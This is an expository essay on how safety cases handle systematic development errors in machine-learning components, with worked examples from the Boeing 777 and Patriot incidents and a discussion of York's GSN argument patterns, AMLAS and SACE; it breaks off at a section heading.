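# Systematic errors in machine-learning development and the safety argument that they are acceptably managed

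## What a systematic development error is, and what a safety case must say about it

In safety engineering, a systematic error is an error with a definite cause in how people specified, designed or made a system. It produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, until someone corrects the cause. For example, if a drug-dose calculator contains a wrong formula, every patient whose data reach that formula gets the wrong dose, and replacing the calculator with another of the same model does not help. Machine learning adds new causes of such errors because a learned component takes its behaviour from example data. A mistake in the data, the training or the software tools can affect that behaviour even if nobody wrote a faulty line of code. Developers who want to put a learned component into a car, an aircraft or a medical device have to argue that they have dealt with these errors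 well enough. In many industries they do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

### Hazards, failures and two kinds of error

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to an accident under some conditions. A car whose brakes release unintentionally is in a hazardous state even on an empty road. A failure occurs when a system or one of its parts stops performing its intended function. Software does not injure anyone on its own, so a software failure is hazardous if it could contribute to a hazard in the surrounding system. A navigation display that misspells a street name has failed, but probably not hazardously.

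Engineers sort the causes of failure into random and systematic ones. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019), a survey of reusable safety designs and arguments, traces random faults to ageing, degradation and electromagnetic radiation in physical parts. Systematic faults come from development mistakes that lead to wrong specifications, designs or implementations. The survey also reports a widespread view that software behaves randomly only when its inputs are random or its hardware is faulty.

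ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines a systematic failure, which is the visible result of a systematic error. *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods*, an article by the car-industry vendor Model Engineering Solutions, paraphrases the definition as a failure that has a definite cause and that engineers can eliminate only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documents or some other associated element. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary by the chip maker Microchip, describes the failure as related to its cause "in a deterministic way". Replacing a worn sensor with a new one fixes the problem, but replacing faulty software with a new copy does not, because the copy has the same fault.

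In machine learning, "error" usually means the difference between a model's output and the right answer, and an error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong. Engineers use "systematic error" to mean a mistake made in developing a system, so a model can have a low error rate and still have a serious systematic error.

### How developers build a learned component

Supervised learning starts from examples that pair an input *x*, such as a camera image, with the right answer, a label *u* such as "pedestrian". The developers choose a family of functions *h*, whose behaviour depends on adjustable parameters *θ*. Training then searches for values of *θ* that reduce a loss, a measure of how far the outputs lie from the labels. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by a French working group from the aviation, rail and car industries, considers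 only off-line learning, in which training ends before the system enters service. It lists three gaps between the function that training finds and the ideal one. The chosen family may contain no function close enough to the ideal (approximation error). The training data are only a sample of all possible inputs (estimation error). The search may stop before it reaches the best function that the data allow (optimisation error).

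Training is a small part of developing a machine-learning component. Engineers first assess the safety of the whole system, settle its architecture and assign safety requirements to the learned component. A safety requirement is a checkable condition that the software must meet so that its contribution to a hazard stays acceptable. Engineers then specify the component and select, label and check the data. After that they pick a model, train it, test it and convert the result into code that runs on the target hardware. They verify that code, integrate it into the system, and operate and maintain it. Delseny and colleagues admit that this sequence is extremely simplified, since real projects loop back, but it gives a usable list of the places where a mistake can enter.

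### Safety cases and their notation

Engineers often draw a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language in which each shape holds one kind of statement. The examples below are about an imaginary pedestrian detector for a car.

| Element | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim, true or false | Labelling errors do not make the detector breach its safety requirement |
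| Strategy | The reasoning that splits a goal into smaller goals | Argue over each way in which labels can go wrong |
| Context | Information that fixes the meaning of a claim | City streets, daylight, up to 50 km/h |
| Assumption | A statement that the argument takes as true without proof | Annotators can recognise a pedestrian at this image resolution |
| Solution | A pointer to the evidence | Report of an independent audit of 5,000 labels |

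Arrows run from each goal through strategies and smaller goals down to solutions, and a second type of arrow links a goal or strategy to its context and assumptions. The diagram makes weaknesses in the argument easier to find, though it does not guarantee that the argument is sound. A reviewer can ask whether the strategy covers every way labels can go wrong, or whether anyone tested the assumption about resolution.

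Gleirscher and Kugele distinguish product-based arguments, with claims such as "system S is free of hazard H", from process-based arguments, with claims such as "the development of system S complies with standard X". A safety case needs both to address development errors, because good practice makes mistakes rarer, but only examining the product can show that a particular mistake is absent.

### Four principles, plus one

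*The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, University of York, 2013) sets out what the argument must cover in a set of principles drawn from the software safety standards of several industries. It calls them the 4+1 model and gives real cases for each principle.

- Principle 1: developers define software safety requirements that address the software's contribution to system hazards. In some infusion pumps the software read one keystroke as several, so that a rate of 10 mL per hour could become 100. A requirement against that specific failure does more than a general demand for correct software.
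- Principle 2: developers preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down into detail. On an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993, the software was meant to keep the spoilers and thrust reversers from deploying in the air. Its detailed conditions for "on the ground" depended on weight on both main landing gear or, for the spoilers alone, on wheel speed. The aircraft touched down banked, on a very wet runway, and met neither condition. Two people died.
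- Principle 3: the software satisfies its safety requirements. Inadequate testing of touchdown sensor signals contributed to the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander.
- Principle 4: developers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software.
- Principle 4+1: confidence in the other four matches the software's contribution to system risk.

Principle 4 addresses development errors. Software can meet every written requirement and still behave dangerously, because its design and implementation add behaviour that the requirements don't mention. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to design decisions that lead to unanticipated behaviours and interactions, and to systematic errors introduced during development. They are concerned only with errors that could lead to hazardous behaviour, not with general software quality. They concede that nobody can trace every error to a hazard, and they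 allow developers to rely on best practice for a time, provided that experience of real incidents supports the choice.

In their reading, existing standards cover the two sources unequally. The standards require evidence that errors introduced during development are absent, but hazard analysis of the software itself, which might reveal the side effects of a design, is the part they all discuss least.

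### A design side effect: the Boeing 777 in 2005

On 1 August 2005 a Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth for Kuala Lumpur when its displays showed warnings that it was flying both too fast and too slow. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth. *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2007) is the official account.

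The problem was in a unit that supplies air data and acceleration values to the flight computers. One of its six accelerometers, number 5, failed in June 2001. It gave high readings, whereas most failed accelerometers give zero, and the software correctly excluded it. But whenever the unit restarted after losing power, the software did not check the memory that recorded the failure, so number 5 became available again. When number 6 failed four years later, the software used number 5 instead, and the upset came about a second after number 6 failed.

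Hawkins and colleagues use the incident to illustrate the side effects of a design. Excluding a bad sensor, restarting cleanly and switching to a reserve are each sensible alone, but the combination was dangerous. Only a deliberate search for failure modes and their effects would have been likely to expose the danger.

The official ATSB account describes a latent software error in the algorithm that managed the sensors, present in every version of the software. In one early version, other functions suppressed its effect. A December 1998 revision, meant to make workshop repairs easier, changed those functions and exposed the error again. Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, call it a bug and a flawed implementation of a requirement, and add that testers had worked from the requirements of the initial design. No test combined a sensor failing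 with high readings, a restart, and a second large failure while the first sensor still read high.

So the standard example of a design side effect also looks like a development error. If the specification required a failed sensor to stay excluded after a restart, the programmers violated it, and this is a development error. If the specification didn't address this, it is a side effect of a design decision that nobody foresaw. A safety case should not rest much on this distinction, but it is useful in practice because design analysis tends to find side effects, while review and testing against requirements tend to find development errors. An argument that relies on only one of these methods leaves the other kind of error poorly covered.

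### A development error: the Patriot failure of 1991

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the failure in part to a loss of precision when the software converted a floating-point number (one with a fractional part) to an integer. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office's report on its investigation, describes the reverse conversion, from an integer to a real number. The mistake doesn't undermine their point, but anyone who uses the example in a safety case should follow the GAO's account.

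The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To predict where a missile would next appear, the computer needed the time in seconds, so it multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has no finite expansion, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out what the cut-off costs. With 23 binary digits after the point, the stored value is 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. The drift over 100 hours follows:

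- Loss per tick of the clock: 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds.
- Ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000.
- Accumulated loss: 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.3433 seconds.

That agrees with GAO's figure. GAO puts the resulting shift in the radar's search area at 7 metres after one hour, 55 after eight, 137 after twenty and 687 after a hundred. The last figure implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after a hundred hours would be about 575 metres. Either shift is far too large, because the system lost its target once the shift exceeded 137 metres, the figure for twenty hours.

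Skeel noticed that this account does not explain why the clock drift mattered. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the software shortens both clock readings by the same tiny fraction, the difference between them is wrong by only 0.0001 per cent, which is too little to matter. According to informants he does not name, programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine while adapting the old software to fast ballistic missiles, but they did not insert it in all of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. The software then subtracted a crude time from an accurate one, so the error no longer cancelled. GAO does not mention the missing calls, but Skeel's version explains why the drift mattered.

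The system was also being used differently. Its designers expected a Patriot to operate for a few hours in one place, but this battery had run for over 100. Two weeks earlier, the Army had received Israeli data that showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Officials corrected the software but did not work out how long a battery could safely run. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. A restart of 60 to 90 seconds would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

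### What counts as a development error in learned software

In both of these cases investigators could point to a particular piece of code, but a trained model's behaviour is spread over thousands or millions of parameters that no programmer chose individually. Delseny and colleagues therefore define a fault in the making of a learned component as a human action, including a choice, that could affect the safety of the system. Their deliberately trivial example is setting all of a neural network's initial weights to zero. They distinguish faults from wrong outputs because, given the statistical nature of learning, even a well-made component will generally produce some wrong outputs.

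The definition is roughly right but too broad, because every model results from hundreds of choices and nearly all of them could affect safety. Three cases involving the imaginary pedestrian detector show how we might narrow it.

Suppose annotators follow a written rule to mark only people who are standing or walking, so they leave a man kneeling to tie his shoe unmarked. This is a development error under any definition, because the rule causes it, it recurs for every kneeling person, and it persists until someone changes the rule and relabels the images. More careful annotation does not help, since careful annotators also follow the rule, and neither does more data labelled the same way. If the test images are labelled under that rule too, the model can score perfectly while missing kneeling people on the street.

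Next, suppose the safety requirement allows the detector to miss 5 per cent of pedestrians in single images, and on a fair test it misses 4.8 per cent. These misses are a performance limit that the specification accepted and the rest of the system should cope with, provided that the 5 per cent limit is strict enough for the hazard and the average hides no pattern. If the limit is too generous, the mistake is in the requirement, and Principle 1 catches it. To see how the average may hide a pattern, take 10,000 test images, each with one pedestrian, 500 of them taken at night. A model that misses 480 pedestrians at night and none by day has an overall error rate of 4.8 per cent and a night-time rate of 96 per cent. If the cause is that the team collected almost no night images for training, although the car will drive at night, that is a development error, even though the model meets the 5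 per cent requirement.

The last case is an input nobody foresaw, such as a person in an inflatable dinosaur costume. Gleirscher and Kugele raise a similar question about a warehouse robot that lacks the function to stop early for moving obstacles. They note that whether this is a systematic fault depends on whether a missing feature counts as a fault, though such a robot would clearly fall short of the state of the art. Their remark suggests a workable test, which is whether a competent analysis of the operating environment would have included the input. If it would have, the omission is a specification error. If not, the input is unforeseen, and the developers need a way to notice it in service and respond. Once someone reports the costume and nobody acts on the report, ignorance no longer explains the failure to handle it. The Army was in roughly that position after it received the Israeli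 data.

### Where the older standards stop fitting

The 5 per cent case shows a difficulty in dividing errors into random and systematic. Safety standards address random hardware faults with failure probabilities and redundant parts, and systematic faults, including those in software, with disciplined development. One view holds that learned software fits neither category, because learning from data mixes the two. Chance affects training through the data sample, the initial parameter values and the order of the examples. But a typical image classifier is fixed once training ends, so any input it misclassifies gets the same wrong answer every time.

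Suppose the car brakes if the detector finds a pedestrian in at least one of three successive frames. If misses were independent, the chance of missing all three would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But successive frames are nearly identical, and a fixed model tends to give the same result on them, so the actual chance could be close to 1 in 20. Running two copies of the same model on separate computers would not reduce that chance.

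A fixed model is software, so its faults are systematic and recur as other software faults do. Removing them seems to be a different problem, because some do not come from a mistake that developers can correct. Retraining from different starting values may cure one wrong output and create another elsewhere, with no mistake in either run. Disciplined work can remove the labelling rule that left out kneeling people, but it cannot bring estimation error to zero while the data remain a sample.

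Delseny and colleagues reach a related conclusion with a simpler argument. They observe that learning algorithms are fundamentally stochastic and that data determine how the resulting software behaves, rather than instructions as in ordinary software. The main standards of the time for aircraft, car and railway software had no objectives for collecting data, labelling them or training a model. This gap is easier to establish than the thesis about mixed error, and it matters more for a safety case because a team could comply with every clause of the standards without ever examining its labels.

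The car industry already had a standard for part of the problem, ISO 21448, which Delseny and colleagues discuss in its earlier form as a publicly available specification. It deals with the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise when a function works as built but does not perform well enough for the situation. This includes functions that use machine learning, while faults remain under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe, and calls for developers to shrink the unknown unsafe group "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort". For automatic emergency braking, one of its annexes uses the rate of rear-end collisions without the system to derive how many kilometres of driving data developers must collect.

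A separate category for insufficient performance is useful, but teams can misclassify correctable errors as performance limits. For example, a team might record its detector's weakness at night as a limit when the cause was its own failure to collect night images. It is safer to look for a correctable cause first and to call the weakness a limit only if the team finds none.

### The working definition, and "acceptably managed"

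From here on, a development error is a systematic error introduced while building a learned component, whether in data, training, tools or deployment. It has an identifiable cause in what people or their tools did, its effect recurs under the same conditions, and correcting the cause removes the error. Wrong outputs that remain after competent work are a performance limit if they fall within a justified requirement. An unforeseen input is one that competent analysis would not have included. A safety case must address all three, with different evidence for each. For development errors, the evidence consists of controls on the work and checks on its results. A performance limit needs measurement and a system that tolerates the wrong outputs, and unforeseen inputs need monitoring in service.

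Following Hawkins and colleagues, the safety argument needs to cover only those development errors that could lead to a hazardous failure. Claiming that these errors are acceptably managed means claiming that the developers have looked for them at every stage, have prevented them, corrected them or contained their effects, and have left a tolerable risk. Gleirscher and Kugele report that British and Australian regulation treats a risk as tolerable when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The more the software contributes to risk, the stronger the evidence must be. York's argument pattern, a reusable argument structure with blanks to fill in, arranges these claims in levels.

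Software can still contain errors when its systematic errors are acceptably managed, and complying with a standard does not show that they are. The manufacturer of the Boeing 777's sensor unit developed the software under DO-178A, the aviation standard at the time, and the error remained through certification and every later version up to the flight from Perth.

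## How to set out the claims about development errors

York's reusable argument for software is a set of five connected patterns. *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (Hawkins and Kelly, 2013) published them together, though Hawkins had created four of the five by the end of 2008. An engineer who fills in the blanks for a particular system gets a single argument that runs from the software as a whole to individual pieces of evidence. The claims about development errors come well down in that argument, and their purpose is easier to understand when the argument is read from the top.

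### From the top claim to a single contribution

The top claim is that the software is acceptably safe to operate within a named system. Three context statements describe the software, the system and the operating context. Below the top claim, the argument splits into the hazards to which the software may contribute, then into the ways it may contribute to each one. In the imaginary pedestrian detector example, one hazard is that the car fails to brake for a person in its path. The detector could contribute by missing the person, by reporting the person too late, or by reporting that a person on the road is on the pavement. Each of these detector failures has its own claim that the developers manage it acceptably.

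This breakdown depends on a list of system hazards and a list of software contributions to them. The argument assumes the list of hazards, because only an analysis of the whole system can establish it, and Hawkins and Kelly accept this assumption only if somebody demonstrates it at that level. They don't allow the list of software contributions to be assumed. It needs its own supporting argument, because a contribution missing from the list never gets a claim. Engineers often take the contributions from a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to combinations of basic events, and the supporting argument then has to defend the quality of that analysis.

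### The argument that repeats at every tier

From here on, the argument follows the development process through its levels, or tiers. The output of each tier must satisfy the requirements of the tier above. Ordinary software might have four tiers: requirements, architecture, detailed design and code. At each tier, developers claim that the design addresses every safety requirement identified there. They can support the claim directly with a test or an analysis at that tier, trace the requirement to the next tier down and make the claim again there, or do both. They continue until evidence supports the claim for every requirement.

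An argument that a system is safe because it satisfies a list of requirements works only if the right requirements are on the list. Two further claims provide the warrant, meaning the reason why satisfying the list counts as being safe. The first is that developers properly carried over the requirements from the tier above, by assigning them to parts of the design, splitting them where necessary and interpreting them for the new level of detail. The second is that "potential hazardous failures at {tier n} are acceptably managed", where the curly brackets mark a blank. This claim covers hazards introduced at the tier itself, because a design step can create a hazard that no requirement mentions, and developers could then satisfy every requirement and still deliver a system with that hazard.

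Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases*, match the pattern to the 4+1 principles. The claim about hazardous failures addresses Principle 4. They say it should show that no systematic errors were introduced while the team created the tier, and that the team eliminated or mitigated unanticipated behaviours arising from its design decisions. For Principle 4+1, they call for a separate confidence argument that records the uncertainties in the main argument and the reasons for trusting it.

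### The hazardous contribution pattern in full

The claim about hazardous failures has its own pattern. The table lists every claim in that pattern, with its name in the catalogue and an example about the labels in the pedestrian detector's training data.

| Name | Claim | Example for the labels |
|---|---|---|
| hazCont | Developers acceptably manage potential hazardous failures at this tier | The team has dealt with the ways in which labels could make the detector dangerous |
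| hazFail | Safety requirements address the hazardous behaviours identified at this tier | The labelling requirements cover each of those ways |
| HSFMident | Developers have correctly identified the hazardous failure modes | An analysis found that partly hidden people and unusual postures could go unmarked |
| SSRderived | Developers have defined safety requirements sufficient to address those failure modes | Annotators must mark every visible person in any posture |
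| Errors | The work at this tier introduces no potentially hazardous design errors | Labelling did not introduce any of the listed errors |
| procError | The process does not introduce hazardous errors | The team tested its labelling rule and trained its annotators |
| desError | The design or code does not contain hazardous errors | An independent audit found no unmarked pedestrians |

The claim hazCont needs both hazFail and Errors. The claim hazFail needs both HSFMident and SSRderived, while the diagram allows Errors to be supported by the process claim procError, the artefact claim desError, or both. A context statement beside Errors lists the potentially hazardous design errors for the tier. Engineers could easily overlook this list, but without it a reviewer cannot tell which mistakes the process was meant to prevent or what the inspectors were looking for.

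In the hazFail half of the pattern, developers turn a failure mode into a new safety requirement, and the main argument must then show that the software satisfies it. In the Errors half, they claim directly that a mistake is absent. In the Boeing 777 case, analysing what happens after a restart could have led the developers to require, under hazFail, that a failed accelerometer stay excluded. In the Patriot case, searching the code for every place that needed the better conversion routine would have provided evidence for the artefact claim under Errors.

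Hawkins and Kelly are not quite consistent about how much support Errors needs. Their diagram allows a claim about either the process or the design alone, but their explanation describes an argument about both. This difference is important for a trained model.

### What an assumption costs, and what the catalogue leaves open

Developers may leave out hazCont at a tier if they can justify doing so. They may also replace it with a bare assumption that they have identified the right requirements for the dangers added there, but Hawkins and Kelly warn that this would significantly reduce assurance. The claim lets a reviewer ask for the failure analysis, the list of errors and the evidence against each, whereas the assumption leaves nothing to examine. The test results then show only that the software meets the requirements the team thought of, as was roughly the case with the tests of the Boeing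 777's sensor unit.

A weaker argument may be reasonable at tiers that add little new design, where a full failure analysis may not reveal enough to justify the effort. Hawkins and Kelly direct developers to an "argument justification" pattern for defending such choices, but the catalogue does not include one. Their text on the hazardous contribution pattern also names three claims that do not appear in its diagram. It refers to an Appendix B of analysis techniques, but the document has only an Appendix A. They do not give detailed guidance on how to show that evidence satisfies a requirement, which they leave to future work.

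A more serious limitation for development errors is that the pattern stops at the process and artefact claims. Hawkins and Kelly require "argument and evidence about the integrity of the design process" but do not describe what would be good enough. The catalogue lists the right questions in a sensible order, but engineers have to find the answers elsewhere. The Safety Critical Systems Club, an association for people who work in system safety, now keeps the patterns in its online collection. The club says that some of the collection needs updating to the current version of Goal Structuring Notation but that the approach remains usable.

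### Weaver's patterns and the trials of 2011

An earlier York catalogue, from Weaver's 2003 doctoral thesis, also linked its patterns into one software argument. Hawkins and Kelly object that Weaver concentrated on mitigating known failure modes in the design and gave too little prominence to other parts of software assurance. The separate claims about errors at each tier seem to be part of their attempt to widen the argument. Weaver also traced requirements and mitigated failures at a single point, whereas the new patterns do both at every tier. The older structure could not easily accommodate unfamiliar technologies, so the new one offers choices about where to supply evidence.

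*Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, 2011) reported two trials on real products. The first was on the Wildcat, an all-terrain vehicle that BAE Systems had adapted to drive itself along a route marked by GPS. When it lost the GPS signal, it estimated its position from an inertial measurement unit, which senses motion, and the error in that estimate grew with time. In a long tunnel, the vehicle could drift into an object it had planned to avoid.

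The researchers already had a safety requirement that the vehicle keep to its last good path until the signal returned. But the pattern starts from a software contribution to a hazard, and the requirement did not include one. It also did not specify whether software or hardware should keep the vehicle on its path. They rewrote it as a failure in which the software does not plan a safe path when the GPS signal is lost or blocked. They then broke the original requirement down further. The software would use the inertial unit during a momentary loss and stop the vehicle after 30 seconds. Both decisions created new dangers, which the researchers recorded next to them. Inertial navigation allowed the drift, and stopping could leave a military vehicle in enemy hands.

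The second trial concerned an aircraft avionics system. One part of its software, the Controller, did the work, while a Safety Monitor checked every critical output and vetoed any that would break a defined safety property. The researchers compared the evidence at each tier with those properties:

- For the software as a whole, system tests checked the safety properties directly.
- At the architecture tier, module tests checked the Safety Monitor against its own specification, which was acceptable if that specification captured the properties.
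- At the class design tier, unit tests checked the code against the design, but nothing showed that the design captured the properties.
- At the source code tier, static analysis checked the code against formal annotations, which again had to capture the properties.

The class design tier had what York calls an assurance deficit, a gap in knowledge or evidence that lowers confidence in a claim. This does not necessarily mean the software is faulty, but every unit test could pass even if the design misstated a safety property. A learned component has the same weakness when a team scores it against labels and nobody has checked the labelling rule against the safety requirement.

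The avionics trial also exposed a deficit in the argument supporting the claim about hazardous failures. The developers had looked for new failure modes at the architecture tier in a fairly unstructured way, and applying the patterns showed that they needed similar analysis at other tiers. The team remarked that much of its attention went to general assurance work that did not address any specific software contribution to a hazard.

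The results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. York researchers tested York's own patterns, and no comparison team tried to find the same deficits without them. The Wildcat argument covered only one aspect of one hazard. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that people new to the patterns applied them with relative ease, but they acknowledge in their abstract that unfamiliar users had difficulties and that better teaching material is needed. None of their reported findings concerns the process claim or the artefact claim, so the trials support the tiered structure much more than the part of it that deals with development errors.

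### AMLAS and its six stages

York later wrote a method specifically for learned components, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains each claim in words. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a revised version with a worked example about stop signs. Both concentrate on off-line supervised learning, and the 2025 paper leaves generative models such as large language models outside its main scope.

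At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument pattern. The letter G marks a goal, and the digit after it is the stage number.

1. **Scoping.** The team describes the component, the system and the operating environment. G1.1 claims that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it. The correctness of those requirements is an assumption here, which the safety case for the whole system has to support.
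2. **Requirements.** The team translates the allocated requirements into terms that suit a model. "Identify pedestrians in their correct position" might become a limit of 10 per cent on how far a predicted box may exceed the smallest box that holds the person. G2.3 claims that the translation is valid, on the evidence of expert review or simulation. G2.2 claims that the model satisfies the result.
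3. **Data.** The team writes requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. G3.2 claims that these requirements are sufficient, and G3.3 that the data satisfy them. The data include verification data, which a separate group keeps from the developers to check the finished model.
4. **Learning.** The developers train candidate models and choose one. G4.2 claims that it satisfies the safety requirements on internal test data. G4.3 claims that the development approach was sufficient, with separate claims about the type of model, its parameters and the process (G4.7).
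5. **Verification.** Testers try the model on the verification data and sometimes prove properties of it mathematically. G5.1 claims that it meets each safety requirement, and G5.2 that verification was independent of development.
6. **Deployment.** The team puts the model on its target hardware, connects it to the rest of the system, and tests and monitors the result. G6.1 claims that the deployed component satisfies its allocated requirements.

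Claim numbers do not always match between the two versions. The journal's diagram of the data argument misprints G3.2 and G3.3 as G2.2 and G2.3, which are already the numbers of two claims about requirements. In 2021, G6.2 was the claim that the component satisfies its safety requirements once integrated into the system. In 2025, it is the claim that differences between the deployment hardware or software and what developers assumed do not compromise those requirements.

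### Where the tiers fit machine learning, and where they do not

Most of the AMLAS development stages can be treated as tiers, with allocated safety requirements at the top, followed by model requirements, data, the trained model and deployed code. Verification is not a tier, because it produces evidence about the model instead of a more detailed design.

In ordinary software, if the design requirements fully capture the software requirements and the code satisfies the design requirements, then the code satisfies the software requirements too. This reasoning fails between the data and the model, because a dataset can satisfy every data requirement while the model trained on it still misses too many people. Hawkins and colleagues therefore word G3.2 in the 2021 guidance so that the data requirements need only make it *possible* to develop a model that satisfies its safety requirements, and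 they state that data alone cannot guarantee it. The 2013 pattern lets developers trace a requirement to the next tier instead of supplying direct evidence, but for a learned component this does not suffice, and somebody has to test the trained model against the requirements themselves.

The main line of argument in AMLAS therefore runs from the model's requirements to the verification results. The data and learning arguments join it from the side at assurance claim points, York's term for marks on the diagram where a reader needs further grounds for confidence. This arrangement resembles the warrants of 2013 and carries a similar risk, since a team short of time may see a side argument as optional once the tests have passed.

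The next table compares the AMLAS claims most relevant to development errors with the 2013 claims. "Carry-over" means the claim that developers properly carried requirements from one tier to the next, and "satisfaction" means direct evidence that a requirement is met.

| AMLAS claim | What it asserts | Work it does in 2013 terms | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2.3 | The model's safety requirements are a valid development of the allocated ones | Carry-over | Whether anyone searched for new failure modes |
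| G3.2 | The data requirements make a satisfactory model possible | Carry-over, from model to data | Whether training will produce such a model |
| G3.3 | The data satisfy the data requirements | Satisfaction, and part of the artefact claim | Errors that break no written data requirement |
| G4.3 | The development approach is sufficient | Process claim, in a weaker form | Which errors the approach prevents |
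| G4.7 | The development process is appropriate for meeting the safety requirements | Process claim, in a weaker form | Mistakes missing from the developers' own log |
| G5.2 | Verification is independent of development | Process claim about the checking | Errors common to both sides, such as a shared labelling rule |
| G6.2 (2021) | The integrated component satisfies its safety requirements | Satisfaction | Conditions outside the tested scenarios |
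| G6.2 (2025) | Deployment differences do not compromise safety | Part of the artefact claim for the deployed component | Errors already in the model before deployment |

In the entry for G4.7, the claims about the type of model, its parameters and the process all rest on the model development log, where developers record their decisions and reasons. The log can show that a choice was deliberate, but it is poor evidence against mistakes the developers did not notice, because they would not have recorded them.

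### The missing claim

The six patterns include claims that the data are "sufficient", that the process is "appropriate", and that deployment differences do not compromise the requirements. None includes an explicit claim that hazardous errors are absent. Whether this is a gap depends on which product of the work one considers.

York's caution seems right for the trained model. Competent training still leaves some wrong outputs, and some wrong outputs of a pedestrian detector are dangerous, so a claim that the model contains no hazardous errors would often be false. Narrowing the claim to development errors does not help, because when the detector misses one person, usually nobody can tell from that miss alone whether a bad labelling rule caused it or whether it would have happened even with good work. Testers can at least check whether the model meets a numerical safety requirement.

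"Sufficient" here means sufficient for the written requirements, and Principle 4 exists because software can meet all of those and still be dangerous. In the earlier example, the data requirement calls for an accurate box for every pedestrian, but the team takes "pedestrian" to mean only people who are standing or walking, as in its labelling rule. The labels then satisfy G3.3, and the log shows a careful process, which supports G4.7. A separate team verifies the model, in line with G5.2, but labels its own images under the same rule, so the model passes. The reviewer finds support for each claim even though the car does not detect people who are kneeling.

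Nothing in the pattern prompts a reviewer to ask how the labels could be wrong, though a sharp reviewer might catch the mistake under G3.2 by asking whether the data requirements are good enough. The 2013 pattern does prompt that question, through the list of potentially hazardous errors attached to the Errors claim. Paterson and colleagues say that how to justify the desired properties of data from a safety point of view is an open question, so G3.2 alone is a weak safeguard against such mistakes.

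Leaving out the absence claim is therefore sound for the model's weights, but it leaves a gap for the data, the training code and the conversion tools, where many errors have a definite form that people can look for. Filling the gap takes fairly little work. At each AMLAS stage, the team can add the 2013 list of potentially hazardous errors and a bounded claim that it has prevented each listed error, corrected it, or shown that what remains stays within the safety requirement. This claim is weaker than the absence of all errors and fits the idea of managing them acceptably. It does not cover errors that nobody thought to list.

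The other half of the 2013 claim, about failure modes, has also partly dropped out of AMLAS. Under the 2021 guidance, the team must analyse the safety of the model's outputs in detail and set new requirements for any hazardous behaviour that emerges. The guidance's deployment argument also includes a claim, G6.6, that the system's design tolerates the erroneous inputs and outputs that the team predicts and logs. Hawkins and colleagues support G6.6 with claims that the system monitors for erroneous behaviour and responds to it acceptably. The 2025 pattern replaces the log and these claims with G6.4, the claim that a process throughout the component's life will manage violations of the deployment assumptions.

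That is a narrower claim, because a detector can miss kneeling people even when every deployment assumption holds, including those about hardware and lighting. The accompanying text does call for continuous checks against the safety requirements and for recovery when the component violates them. It also describes a decision-support system for prostate cancer whose deployment revealed a hazardous condition the designers had not identified. The system could correctly classify tissue as positive but mark too little of it on the tissue map. This discovery led to a reassessment of the original hazard analysis, and it is a good reason to keep an explicit claim about failure modes in the argument.

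### Hazardous failures in York's guidance for whole systems

AMLAS covers only the learned component. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is a companion method for the system around it. York first issued SACE in July 2022, and the 2026 revision mainly changes the verification stage. SACE covers the steps from the concept of an autonomous system to the requirements for its sub-systems, then verification of the sub-systems and of the whole system. It leaves individual components to other guidance, including AMLAS for those that use machine learning.

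SACE stays closer to the 2013 catalogue than AMLAS does. Hawkins and colleagues base its argument for breaking down a design on York's software patterns and keep the choice between evidence at one tier and a further argument at the next. They also repeat, word for word, the claim that potential hazardous failures at each tier are acceptably managed. This claim has its own stage, in which engineers identify potential hazardous failures at a tier, define mitigations for them and fill in the argument. These activities correspond to the failure-mode half of the 2013 pattern. Engineers review and justify the design at each tier in the previous stage.

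A team that follows both SACE and AMLAS could lose the claim about development errors when it moves from one to the other. SACE repeats the claim at each tier down to the learned component, but AMLAS, which covers that component, has no claim of that form. The simplest precaution is to restate the claim at the top of the component's argument and support it with the AMLAS claims, the list of errors and an analysis of the model's failure modes.

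### Can one of the two error claims be enough?

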